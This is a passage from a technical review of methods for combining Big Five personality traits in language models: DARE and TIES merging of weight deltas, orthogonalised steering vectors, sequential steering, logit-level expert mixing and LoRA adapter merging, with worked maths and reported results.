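
The squared length does not. A surviving entry contributes a_i²/(1 − p)², and it survives with probability 1 − p, which gives

E‖â‖² = Σ (1 − p) · a_i² / (1 − p)² = ‖a‖² / (1 − p)

Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the product of the two lengths. Each length grows by a factor of about 1/√(1 − p), so

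cos(â, b̂) ≈ (1 − p) cos(a, b)

If two trait deltas have a cosine similarity of 0.30, DARE reduces it to about 0.15 at a drop rate of p = 0.5, and to 0.03 at p = 0.9. With billions of entries, chance variation around these values should be small.

The cosine falls after DARE because the deltas are longer, not because DARE has separated the traits. The dot product in the numerator is as large as before. A thinned delta can be written as â = a + ε, where the noise ε averages zero and has an expected squared length of ‖a‖² p/(1 − p). At a drop rate of p = 0.5, the noise is about as long as the delta itself, and at p = 0.9 it is about three times as long. Because the noise in one delta is unrelated to the noise in the other, it makes any pair of deltas look closer to perpendicular.

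Suppose both deltas contain the same component s. Each thinned delta still contains s on average, so their sum still contains 2s. Orthogonalisation, by contrast, subtracts the overlap from one of the vectors. The role of the noise is clear when both deltas use the same mask, because the expected inner product then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), as the squared lengths do, and the cosine stays at about 0.30 even though DARE has dropped just as many entries.

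The same argument applies to the interference term φ₁ᵀHφ₂. With independent masks, its expected value does not change:

E[φ̂₁ᵀHφ̂₂] = φ₁ᵀHφ₂

DARE does not, to this order of approximation, reduce interference between traits on average. Something else must explain why scores in the five-trait merges by Sun and colleagues followed the coefficients more closely with DARE (correlation 0.646) than with plain addition (0.575) or TIES (0.577).

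Lee and colleagues' measurements of a merge of a maths model with a coding model can be used to check the algebra. At a drop rate of 0.9, DARE changed 19.0% of the weights, which is the share expected from two independent masks that each keep 10%. The merged delta was 2.85 times as long as the plain average. The formula predicts a ratio of √10, or 3.16, for two perpendicular deltas, and 2.85 for equally long deltas with a cosine similarity of about 0.26.

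### Why the noise is sometimes harmless

Yu and colleagues could often drop 90% of a delta's entries with little loss, even though dropping and rescaling at that rate adds noise three times as long as the delta itself. They could drop 99% from a 70-billion-parameter maths model, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed at that rate. Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, so many of the random errors cancel. Fine-tuning also typically changed individual weights by less than 0.002, so even the enlarged entries were small. In a 7-billion-parameter maths model with 90% of the delta removed, the internal representations of the text kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. Without the rescaling, similarity fell to about 0.68.

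DARE can fail when deltas are large. Yu and colleagues calculated the delta between Llama 2 and a coding model derived from it through a long extra stage of training on code. Many entries exceeded 0.01, and dropping just 10% of the entries reduced the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 63.4 to 0. When they calculated the delta from Code Llama, a nearer ancestor, the entries were usually below 0.0002. A personality delta from 10,000 short dialogues is probably small enough for DARE to do no harm.

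TIES and DARE rest on different assumptions about which entries in a delta are useful. TIES treats small entries as dispensable. Yu and colleagues compared random dropping with dropping the smallest entries and found that random dropping usually worked better, especially at high drop rates, which they attributed to the combined contribution of the small entries. If a trait consists of a few large changes, trimming should preserve it. A conversational manner might instead depend on small changes to many weights, in which case trimming to the largest 20% of entries would weaken it, while DARE would preserve it on average.

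### Comparisons with plain addition

In their 2026 survey, Song and Zheng credit TIES and DARE with reducing interference, but write that the question of when interference becomes impossible to resolve "remains open". Head-to-head tests on language models are less favourable, particularly to TIES.

In Yadav and colleagues' own tests, TIES beat plain addition in all five comparisons when the settings were tuned on validation data, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Without tuning, it won three of four comparisons and lost on T5-base, scoring 69.7 against 73.2. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks. With two tasks, both methods kept nearly all of the specialists' performance, so TIES may have little to repair for a developer who wants only extraversion and agreeableness.

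Yu and colleagues merged three 13-billion-parameter models, one for following instructions, one for maths and one for code. They scored the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HumanEval:

| Models merged | Test | Plain addition | Plain + DARE | TIES | TIES + DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, maths | GSM8K | 66.3 | 66.3 | 15.8 | 36.2 |
| Instructions, code | HumanEval | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 |
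| Maths, code | GSM8K | 64.7 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 64.8 |
| All three | GSM8K | 58.5 | 56.5 | 62.6 | 58.0 |
| All three | HumanEval | 18.3 | 23.2 | 22.0 | 29.3 |

The first row comes closest in these studies to showing a lost trait. The maths specialist scored 64.2 by itself, but after merging with TIES the maths score fell to 15.8, while the merged model followed instructions slightly better than the instruction specialist. Yu and colleagues suggest that trimming causes the losses under TIES. A lopsided sign election could have the same effect, and these scores fit either explanation. Used with plain addition, DARE changed the maths scores by two points or less and raised the coding scores by four or five.

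In a larger study from late 2025, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata took four Llama and Qwen models and twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets of two to twelve versions and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Merging two versions changed the base model's average score by −0.02 points with plain addition and +0.11 with TIES. Merging twelve raised it by 1.02 points with plain addition and 0.13 with TIES. They did not test DARE.

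Hitit and colleagues' "plain addition" divides the sum by the number of models. The deltas were nearly perpendicular, so averaging them left a short merged delta that could do little harm. When they turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose. TIES did best at a coefficient of 0.1, the lowest they tried, and got worse as the coefficient increased. They suspect that trimming and electing signs prevent unrelated changes from cancelling out, so large, arbitrary changes accumulate. Trait deltas, with similarities above 0.3, would cancel less under averaging than these did. The study also scores merges on general ability, so a merge that barely changes the base model looks safe, whereas a personality merge that changed it so little would fail to add the traits.

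Specialist models are usually compatible. Hitit and colleagues also merged three maths and three medical models. On both sets of subjects, the six-model merge performed almost as well as merges within one field, with either plain addition or TIES.

Lee and colleagues studied merges that go badly wrong. Their main example merged a maths model and a coding model based on Qwen2.5-7B. The base model averaged 68.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 49.5 for plain averaging, 61.1 for TIES and 30.0 for DARE with a drop rate of 0.9. TIES clearly improved on plain averaging, but the merged model still scored below the base model. On a separate version of HumanEval, the base model scored 62.8 and all three merges scored 0.

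Sign conflict was a poor predictor of such collapses. Across 22 merges, Lee and colleagues found that measures of sign conflict tended to be higher in the harmless merges. In a merge of eight lightly fine-tuned models, opposite signs accounted for 72% of the disagreement between deltas (measured as variance), yet the score was 68.0 against a base of 68.1. In a merge of a coding model with its instruction-tuned version, opposite signs accounted for 1.3% of the disagreement, and the score fell to 39.3.

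A better predictor was c√(I/K), where K is the number of deltas, c is the coefficient applied to their average, and I is the average variance of the deltas' entries across models. This score rises with both the size of the changes and the disagreement between them. It exceeded the danger threshold for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the fifteen harmless ones. A merge of the maths model with a role-play model, the closest of the 22 to a personality merge, scored about a hundredth of that threshold and left benchmark performance unchanged. Personality deltas of modest size are therefore unlikely to wreck a model, though they could still weaken each other.

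Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM, which averages the deltas and then shrinks every entry by a threshold, setting entries smaller than the threshold to zero. It restored the maths-and-code merge's score to 67.8. But the resulting delta was only 2.2% as long as the plain average, and the plain average scored 68.1 when scaled down to the same length. The PRISM merge was slightly better at coding than the base model, but it solved 30.2% of a set of harder maths problems, compared with 53.6% for the maths specialist. A trait merged this way might be barely noticeable.

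TIES also did poorly with LoRA adapters. In *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) merged adapters for tasks in four test suites, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. On average, simple averaging scored 0.497, plain addition and DARE both scored 0.458, and TIES scored 0.414. TIES beat plain addition on some suites but was far behind on others. For Qwen on specialised subjects, TIES scored 0.403 and plain addition 0.653.

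An older method, RegMean, reached 0.684 in the same comparison. It chooses the merged weights so that each layer's outputs stay as close as possible to those of every specialist on that specialist's own inputs. As Yadav and colleagues give the formula,

θ_merged = (Σ X_tᵀX_t)⁻¹ Σ X_tᵀX_t θ_t

where X_t holds the inputs that reach the layer when the model works on task t. If all the X_t are the same, they cancel, and the formula becomes the plain average of the models. Extraverted and agreeable models respond to the same prompts, so their X_t would be similar, and RegMean would probably lose much of its advantage on traits.

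## The view that traits are coupled inside the model

Bhandari and colleagues think interference starts when a language model learns about personality from human text, before the arithmetic of combining deltas that TIES and DARE try to fix. In that text, curious writers may often be warm and lively too, so the model wouldn't need a separate internal direction for each of the Big Five traits. If it learned overlapping directions, pushing it towards openness would also make it more agreeable and less neurotic, even if the vectors were made perpendicular.

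Their evidence comes from steering activations with one vector at a time, so it concerns cross-trait effects, not interference between two vectors. The effects of coupled traits can still add, as the side effects on carelessness did in *PERSONA*.

### Making two vectors perpendicular

Suppose the extraversion vector is e = (1, 0) and the openness vector is o = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The greedy method, called Gram–Schmidt, keeps the first vector and subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first:

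o − (o · e)e = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Rescaled to length 1, the new openness vector is (0, 1) and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original, while the extraversion vector is unchanged. If the order were reversed, only the extraversion vector would change. The symmetric method, named after Per-Olov Löwdin, instead turns both vectors away from each other by the same angle. It gives (0.95, −0.32) for extraversion and (0.32, 0.95) for openness, each with a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its original.

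Bhandari and colleagues built vectors for Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B from texts high and low in each trait, and steered under six conditions. For Llama, they also measured the largest cosine left between any two vectors and how much of each original vector survived:

| Condition | Treatment of the five vectors | Largest cosine left | Signal retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | None | – | – |
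| Soft whitening | Reduces all overlaps together | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Greedy | Subtracts overlaps one vector at a time | 0 | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| Selective | Subtracts only overlaps above 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| Soft projection | Subtracts half of each overlap above 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Fully orthogonal | Turns all five apart symmetrically | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

Soft whitening made the vectors perpendicular and retained as much signal as the fully orthogonal condition, so the two are probably the same treatment in practice. Any difference between their scores is therefore a rough indication of noise. In Ministral, the scores never differ by more than 0.33.

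### Steering one trait moves the others

The steered models answered interview questions from the Big Five Inventory, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5. Bhandari and colleagues subtracted the score under negative steering from the score under positive steering, so the largest possible effect is 4. Each cell below gives the effect on the intended trait, followed by the largest effect on any other trait:

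| Steered trait | Llama, unmodified | Llama, orthogonal | Ministral, unmodified | Ministral, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 / −3.5 (N) | 2.9 / −3.0 (N) | 3.3 / 3.3 (A) | 3.1 / 2.8 (A) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 / −2.9 (N) | 2.9 / 2.6 (A) | 2.2 / −2.0 (N) | 2.4 / 2.0 (A) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 / −3.1 (N) | 3.0 / −2.5 (N) | 3.1 / 3.3 (A) | 3.3 / 3.0 (A) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 / 2.8 (C) | 3.7 / −3.1 (N) | 2.7 / −3.3 (N) | 2.8 / −2.3 (N) |
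| Neuroticism | 3.1 / −3.1 (A) | 3.2 / −3.1 (A) | 0.7 / −1.2 (E) | −0.1 / −1.1 (E) |

Orthogonalisation reduced the side effects only slightly. On average, the largest side effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral. With fully orthogonal vectors, steering Llama on openness still changed extraversion by 3.0, agreeableness by 2.7 and conscientiousness by 1.9. Extraversion changed slightly more than openness did. Bhandari and colleagues describe such changes as movement along a broader social axis.

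These figures probably overstate the problem for a developer who wants only the high poles. In the same group's earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, unsteered Llama scored 1.6 on neuroticism. The lowest possible score is 1, so steering towards openness could lower neuroticism by no more than 0.6. Most of the −3.5 in the table must therefore come from steering away from openness, which must have raised neuroticism to at least 4.5. One reply in the earlier paper suggests how this happens. When steered towards low conscientiousness and asked about an essay for a test, the model plans to improvise, then predicts failure and ends with "My brain hurts! I wanna sleep!", a reply that a judge could reasonably call neurotic.

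In Llama, the greedy condition reversed the effects of two vectors. The conscientiousness vector lowered conscientiousness by 3.00, and the extraversion vector lowered extraversion by 3.13. A flipped sign is a more likely explanation than the one Bhandari and colleagues give, which is that the order of subtraction destroyed the vectors' meaning. Subtracting an overlap can shorten a vector but can't make it point the opposite way, whereas standard software for this calculation sometimes returns a vector with its sign reversed. Such a reversal would give a retained signal of −1.00.

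With its sign corrected, the greedy conscientiousness vector raises conscientiousness by 3.00, lowers extraversion by 2.33, and moves the other three traits by 0.22 or less. The fully orthogonal version moved agreeableness by 2.56 and neuroticism by −2.00. This suggests that the amount of coupling depends on which perpendicular vectors one chooses, but the evidence is only one vector in one model. In Ministral, the greedy conscientiousness vector still moved agreeableness as much as conscientiousness.

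### Why perpendicular vectors can move the same trait

Let s_E be the model's extraversion score, treated as a function of the activations h at one layer. For a small push α along a vector v,

s_E(h + αv) ≈ s_E(h) + α g_E · v

where g_E lists how strongly the score responds to each activation. An openness vector o leaves extraversion alone if g_E · o = 0. Orthogonalisation guarantees something else, that e · o = 0. The vector e comes from average activations on two sets of texts, while g_E depends on what the later layers do with those activations and how the judge scores the result. The two need not point the same way.

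If g_E = (0.9, 0.4) in the two-dimensional example, each unit of the greedy openness vector (0, 1) raises extraversion by 0.4, even though that vector is perpendicular to the extraversion vector. If agreeableness responds along (0.7, 0.7), each unit of either vector raises agreeableness by 0.7.

The formula also suggests a different repair, which is to estimate g for all five traits and choose an openness vector perpendicular to the g's of the other four. Such a vector can still change openness as long as the openness g is not a linear combination of the others. Bhandari and colleagues did not try this, so their results count only against the geometric repair they tried. This one might still fail, because g changes with the prompt and the straight-line approximation breaks down under strong steering. Separating two traits with nearly parallel g's also requires very strong steering.

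The results also do not show that the coupling is inside the model. The high-openness texts used to build the vectors may be warmer than the low-openness texts. GPT-4o-mini may also score imaginative answers as sociable, and no change to the vectors could remove that overlap in the scoring.

The vectors may also no longer have been perpendicular when they entered the model. The earlier paper's method projects every vector onto a shared subspace before steering, and Bhandari and colleagues kept that subspace fixed across conditions. Three dimensions accounted for 96% of the variance among Llama's five trait directions. If Bhandari and colleagues used only those three dimensions, the five projected vectors could not all be perpendicular.

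(The 96% is less striking than it sounds. Subtracting the mean from five vectors leaves at most four dimensions of variation, and three of those would hold 75% even if the original vectors were perpendicular and equally long.)

### What orthogonalisation costs

Bhandari and colleagues also report that orthogonalising the vectors made the text less fluent. On a scale from 1 to 5, fluency for openness in Llama fell from 5.0 under positive steering and 3.8 under negative steering to about 4.4 and 2.8. Fluency fell most for extraversion, from 4.9 and 4.3 to 3.8 and 3.6. They conclude that the vectors share components needed for fluent writing, and that orthogonalisation removes them.

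The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. The higher scores come from the earlier paper, not from a new run without orthogonalisation. For openness, the selective and soft conditions changed the vectors less than the fully orthogonal one but lost about as much fluency. If missing shared components caused the loss, these two conditions should have lost less. The fluency prompt printed in the earlier paper also includes a question about how strongly the answer reflects the trait, so it is unclear what the scores measure.

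*Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports a different drawback. Making all five traits strictly orthogonal substantially reduced the steering effect, so the method separates only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Extraversion and openness, at 0.68, are the closest pair. In the later paper, by contrast, the average effect on the intended trait stayed at 3.1 in Llama and fell only from 2.4 to 2.3 in Ministral. That paper's symmetric method preserves most of each vector, so the loss of strength in the first paper may reflect how it orthogonalised the vectors.

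### Adding more steering vectors

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, did apply several vectors at once. Their 36 traits are writing styles, such as formal tone, rhetorical questions and rhyme, not the Big Five. They first tuned each vector alone, looking for the strongest expression of the style that kept coherence at 75 or more out of 100. Then they combined pairs in four ways, one of them at two different layers. The table gives the change in average style score from using each vector alone, and the coherence of the result:

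| Method | Qwen, style | Qwen, coherence | Llama, style | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalise, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

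Every method lost at least 15 points of expression. Expression kept falling as the number of vectors rose to four. With four vectors, most methods showed either none of the requested styles or their opposites.

Combinations may fail for reasons other than coupling between traits. Averaging two vectors halves the strength of each, and averaging four leaves a quarter. With equal-length averaging, coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added vectors, and they suggest that the overall strength should have increased too. The other two methods have the opposite problem, because each vector was already tuned close to the point where the text becomes incoherent, and adding a second at full strength would probably push the model past it. Unrelated styles could fail in the same way.

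*ORBIT* (2026) gives two geometric reasons why adding steering vectors works poorly. The vectors differ in length, so the longest dominates. Some pairs also partly cancel, such as "concise" and "expert" (cosine similarity −0.45), while others reinforce each other, such as "casual" and "empathetic" (0.46). *ORBIT* replaces addition with rotations in perpendicular subspaces. A rotation changes the direction of the activations but not their length, so no single vector can dominate. But perpendicular subspaces, like perpendicular vectors, do not guarantee that the traits will stay separate in the model's behaviour.

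Results also depend on which traits are combined. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which summing vectors for abstract safety concepts largely failed, and a small 2025 test that successfully combined two formatting-style instructions by placing their vectors at separate layers. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the result of combining two traits depended on whether the model shows each trait by default, as with respectfulness, or shows it readily when steered, as with impoliteness.

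### Fitting each vector to a model already steered

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that combined vectors fail because of how researchers train them. Each vector normally comes from the activations of an unsteered model. Once an extraversion vector is active at layer 12, the activations at layer 15 no longer resemble those used to make the agreeableness vector, so the agreeableness vector may now point the wrong way.

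Their remedy, sequential adaptive steering, trains the vectors in order:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell high-trait from low-trait texts by their activations, and use its weights as the first steering vector.
2. Run the model with the first vector switched on at randomly chosen strengths, and record the activations at the layer chosen for the second trait.
3. Train the second classifier on these activations mixed with unsteered ones, and use its weights as the second vector.
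4. Continue in the same way, with all the earlier vectors active.

The random strengths are what separate the vectors. Let w be the weights of the second classifier, x an unsteered activation, and u the shift that the first vector causes at this layer. The classifier then computes

w · (x + αu) = w · x + α(w · u)

Since α is random, the last term carries no information about whether the text is high or low in the second trait. It only adds noise, which training reduces by making w · u small. The classifier therefore learns to ignore the change that the first vector produces later in the model, while still separating the two sets of texts as well as possible. Gram–Schmidt would instead make w perpendicular to the first vector itself.

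Hoppe and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B model on a profile of high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a large rise usually means garbled output:

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
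| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| In sequence, at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The sequential vectors moved all three traits in the intended direction at about half the perplexity of the independent ones. The layers had to be well chosen, since the profile hardly changed at random layers. Scores on two tests of truthfulness and common sense stayed the same.

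This is the best evidence that changing the vectors can fix a combination of personality traits that otherwise fails. It doesn't contradict the coupling results, because Bhandari and colleagues measured whether the other traits stayed the same, while this table shows whether three chosen traits reached their targets. Hoppe and colleagues also plot all five traits and describe the spillover as minimal, but their comparison of methods gives no scores for openness or conscientiousness.

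The profile was also partly easy to produce, because agreeableness and neuroticism point in opposite directions in Llama, so lowering one helps to raise the other. Raising both extraversion and neuroticism is harder, because they also oppose each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.46 in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. Extraversion moved least of the three. Hoppe and colleagues add that each further trait lowers the strength at which the others can safely be applied.

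### When two traits can be expressed together

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem on the same question. It concerns two traits, i and j, whose steering vectors v_i and v_j point along unit directions μ_i and μ_j with cosine similarity c. The model receives the first vector at full strength and the second at strength λ:

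h(λ) = h + v_i + λv_j

The theorem assumes that a trait's score rises almost linearly as the activations move along the trait's direction, with an error that grows with the square of the distance moved. It also assumes that training a model on a trait mainly amplifies the part of the activations already along that direction, with a small remainder of relative size β. Finally, it assumes that each vector, used alone, brings its own trait close to the maximum.

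Under these assumptions, if c is zero or positive, both traits come close to their maximum whenever

λ ≥ 1 − c + Cβ

for some constant C, although a very large λ increases the error for the first trait. If c is negative, no value of λ works: at least one trait always falls short by some fixed amount.

A simplified version, in which both vectors have length 1 and there are no errors, shows why. The push along the first trait's direction is 1 + λc, and the push along the second is c + λ. Suppose both must be at least 1. If c is positive, any positive λ meets the first condition, and the second requires λ ≥ 1 − c. If c is negative, the first requires λ ≤ 0 and the second requires λ > 1, so no λ meets both.

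The steering directions for extraversion and agreeableness in Llama have a cosine similarity of 0.25, so a λ of about 0.75 plus the allowance for error would be enough. In the negative case, the theorem fixes the first vector's strength at 1, so it does not rule out other strengths. In the simplified version, giving both vectors strength 1/(1 + c) restores the full push along both directions. For extraversion and neuroticism, that strength is about 1.84. These larger strengths disturb the model more and may take it outside the range where scores rise linearly.

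Ma and colleagues' experiments concern a more stable way to measure personality and do not test the theorem by combining traits. The theorem is also about expressing two traits, not isolating them, so openness could rise along with extraversion and agreeableness without contradicting it.

### From activations to weights

Some arguments for coupling also apply to trait deltas. Two perpendicular deltas can both raise agreeableness, for the same reason that two perpendicular steering vectors can. If the overlap comes from the training texts or the judge's definition of a trait, changing the weights instead of the activations won't remove it. Sun and colleagues made their deltas from the same BIG5-CHAT dialogues used to make the steering vectors that Bhandari and colleagues tested.

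The effect sizes and cosine similarities do not carry over. Because a delta's effect depends on the input, fine-tuning can more easily raise extraversion without changing agreeableness, as long as the training examples separate the two traits.

Work on LoRA adapters tests orthogonality in the weights directly, though not for personality. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, argue that it matters less whether adapters are perpendicular to each other than whether each is perpendicular to the other tasks' data. An adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix W₀. With two adapters, an activation h₁ from the first task gives

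(W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h₁ = (W₀ + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The last term is the unwanted contribution of the second adapter. To keep it small, the method collects activations from the other tasks before training and initializes A₂ along the directions in which those activations vary least. A₂ remains trainable because freezing it made the specialist less accurate.

On eight language-understanding tasks, this raised the average score of plain addition from 70.0 to 76.6 in RoBERTa-large, an older text model, and from 63.3 to 72.8 in Llama3-8B. More than half of the gain in Llama came from one grammar task, where the score rose from 10.0 to 52.9. With TIES, the Llama average fell from 53.0 to 52.7. The specialists' own scores barely dropped in RoBERTa and rose slightly in Llama.

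The method has the same problem with traits as the penalty Yoshida and colleagues proposed, because an agreeableness adapter that barely responds to the prompts it shares with extraversion would have little effect on agreeableness.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, made the adapters' outputs exactly perpendicular. Their method randomly assigns each output of a layer to at most one adapter, so no two adapters change the same output. They trained 30 adapters for an image generator, each on one object or animal, and merged every pair in three ways: plain addition, random dropping with overlaps allowed, and random dropping without overlaps. The second method is a control for the third, because the two differ only in whether the outputs are exactly perpendicular.

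Five people judged which images better represented both concepts, and they preferred plain addition to the orthogonal merge in 81.3% of cases. They chose the orthogonal version of dropping over the other version 52.7% of the time, which is close to chance. Image quality followed the same order, so dropping outputs visibly damaged the images and orthogonality recovered very little of the loss. Concepts such as a dog and a teapot are also much easier to tell apart than two personality traits that share the same sentences.

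There is little evidence from language-model adapters. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) merged adapters for different fields of knowledge and found that neither cosine similarity nor a measure of orthogonality predicted performance well. But the merged Llama models answered only about 0.5% of the test questions correctly, which makes it very hard to tell a good merge from a bad one.

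Sequential training might suit trait deltas better than any of these methods. A developer could fine-tune the agreeableness delta on a model that already carries the extraversion delta at randomly varying strength. The second delta would then learn to work alongside the first without having to ignore the prompts they share. Hoppe and colleagues did not try this on weights, and it would lose part of the appeal of merging, because a developer could no longer train the two deltas separately and then add them.

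## The view that traits should be combined by separate experts or joint training

A developer who merges deltas as a fixed sum chooses the coefficients once and uses the same merged weights for every message. Coefficients that suit small talk may be wrong for an argument, because interference between deltas depends on the input. Researchers who study controlled text generation, where a text must have several chosen properties at once, have developed two alternatives. Some keep a separate model or adapter for each property and combine them at each generation step. Others train a single model on combinations of properties.

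Part of the case for this view is an objection to any simple sum, whether of weights or outputs. In *Palette of Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that linear combinations of single-attribute models often overlook what the attributes have in common, which can lead to conflicts.

### Adding scores instead of weights

DExperts, a method from 2021, leaves every model's weights alone and combines the models' outputs. For one trait, it runs three models on the same text: the base model, an expert fine-tuned towards the high pole and an anti-expert fine-tuned towards the low pole. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, give the formula as

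P(next token) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. With several traits, one adds a difference for each:

P(next token) = softmax(z + Σ αᵢ(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻))

Language model arithmetic, which Dekoninck and colleagues introduced in 2023, can use the same formula without any fine-tuning. One model produces both z⁺ and z⁻ under two different system prompts, such as instructions to write a very polite story and a very impolite one.

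As an example, take a user who writes "I got the job". The base model is equally likely to open its reply with "Drinks" (as in "Drinks tonight!"), "Congratulations" or "You" ("You earned it!"). The second and third columns below are invented differences between expert and anti-expert, and both coefficients are 1:

| Opening | Extraversion difference | Agreeableness difference | Extraversion alone | Agreeableness alone | Scores added | Probabilities averaged |
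|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 2.0 | 0 | 57% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Congratulations | 1.5 | 1.5 | 35% | 35% | 58% | 35% |
| You | 0 | 2.0 | 8% | 57% | 21% | 33% |

Adding the two experts' scores makes "Congratulations" the most likely opening because it suits both traits, although neither expert gives it the highest score. Averaging their probabilities makes the three openings almost equally likely, so the model would often open with a word that suits only one trait. Adding scores is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants both traits in the same reply.

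Adding scores also meets the condition for perfect addition exactly, because the formula adds the effects on the logits, with no interference term, at least for the next token after a given text. Subtracting the anti-expert also removes whatever the expert and anti-expert have in common, such as a chatty style, but each expert's effects on other traits remain.

In the main direct comparison, adding models' output scores worked less well than interpolating their weights. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on blends of data from two poles, such as 30% polite and 70% impolite text. They tested which method best reproduced these models' attribute scores without training on each blend. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.051 for interpolating the weights of the two pole models, 0.109 for DExperts and 0.152 for model arithmetic. In four other models, interpolation beat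 DExperts by 0.005 to 0.031.

That test varied one attribute at a time. A test with pairs measured how far the score of one attribute, held fixed, moved as the other varied. It moved less with weight interpolation than with DExperts, and about as much as with model arithmetic. Adding output scores exactly therefore separated the attributes no better than interpolating weights, probably because much of the spillover was already present in the single-attribute models.

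### LoRA adapters and a common error in adding them

Keeping a full copy of the model for each trait takes a lot of memory, so most expert systems use LoRA adapters. An adapter adds a delta BA, the product of two thin matrices, to a weight matrix W₀. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many.

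The true sum of two adapters' deltas is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. It is tempting to add the small matrices separately and multiply afterwards, but this gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms combine one adapter's output directions with the other's input directions, a pairing that neither training run produced. If each matrix were a single number, with factors 2 and 1 for the first adapter and 1 and 3 for the second, the true sum would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Adding the factors first gives (2 + 1) × (1 + 3) = 12, and the cross terms account for the extra 7.

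The wrong result also changes with how an adapter is factored. Factors of 4 and 0.5 describe the same first adapter as 2 and 1, because the product is still 2, but the factor-wise result becomes 5 × 3.5 = 17.5. Concatenation avoids this problem by placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and A₁ above A₂, which gives a larger adapter whose product is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Its rank is the sum of the two ranks, so it takes more memory.

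This error is easy to make with standard software. *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Adsul, Devarangadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the merge options in PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters. The paper describes the "linear" option as a weighted sum of deltas, but its formulas multiply each factor by the square root of its weight and add the factors separately. This gives each adapter's own product the right weight but leaves the cross terms in. With weights of one half, the example above gives 6 instead of 2.5.

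It is less clear how much harm the cross terms do in practice. Adsul and colleagues report that linear merging scored 71% on a test of physical common sense and 78% on a test of logical entailment. The single-task adapters scored 46% and 52%, no better than guessing, since each question has two possible answers. Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, merged eight image-classification adapters. Plain addition kept 63.8% of the specialists' accuracy, and a "linear" adapter merge, probably the same factor-wise one, kept 63.7%. The cross terms may matter more for personality, where a small change in tone can count as a change in a trait. Anyone who finds interference between two trait adapters should first check that the software added the products.

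Jeong and colleagues' own method gives each adapter many coefficients instead of one. A rank-16 adapter is a sum of 16 matrices, each the product of one column of B and one row of A, and the method learns a separate weight for each matrix. This kept 74.0% of specialist accuracy, and a version that first finds a shared set of directions for all the adapters kept 76.3%. The method trains these weights by rewarding confident predictions, which makes sense for naming a road sign. Traits would need a different training signal, because a model can be confident in its next token whether that token sounds extraverted or reserved.

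### What a router can do

The coefficients in all these merges are still fixed once the model is in use. A mixture of experts keeps the adapters separate and lets the coefficients vary with the input:

y = W₀x + Σ gᵢ(x)BᵢAᵢx

The weights gᵢ(x) come from a router, a small network trained together with the adapters or after them. P-Tailor and P-React apply this design to personality, using LoRA experts that specialise in particular Big Five traits.

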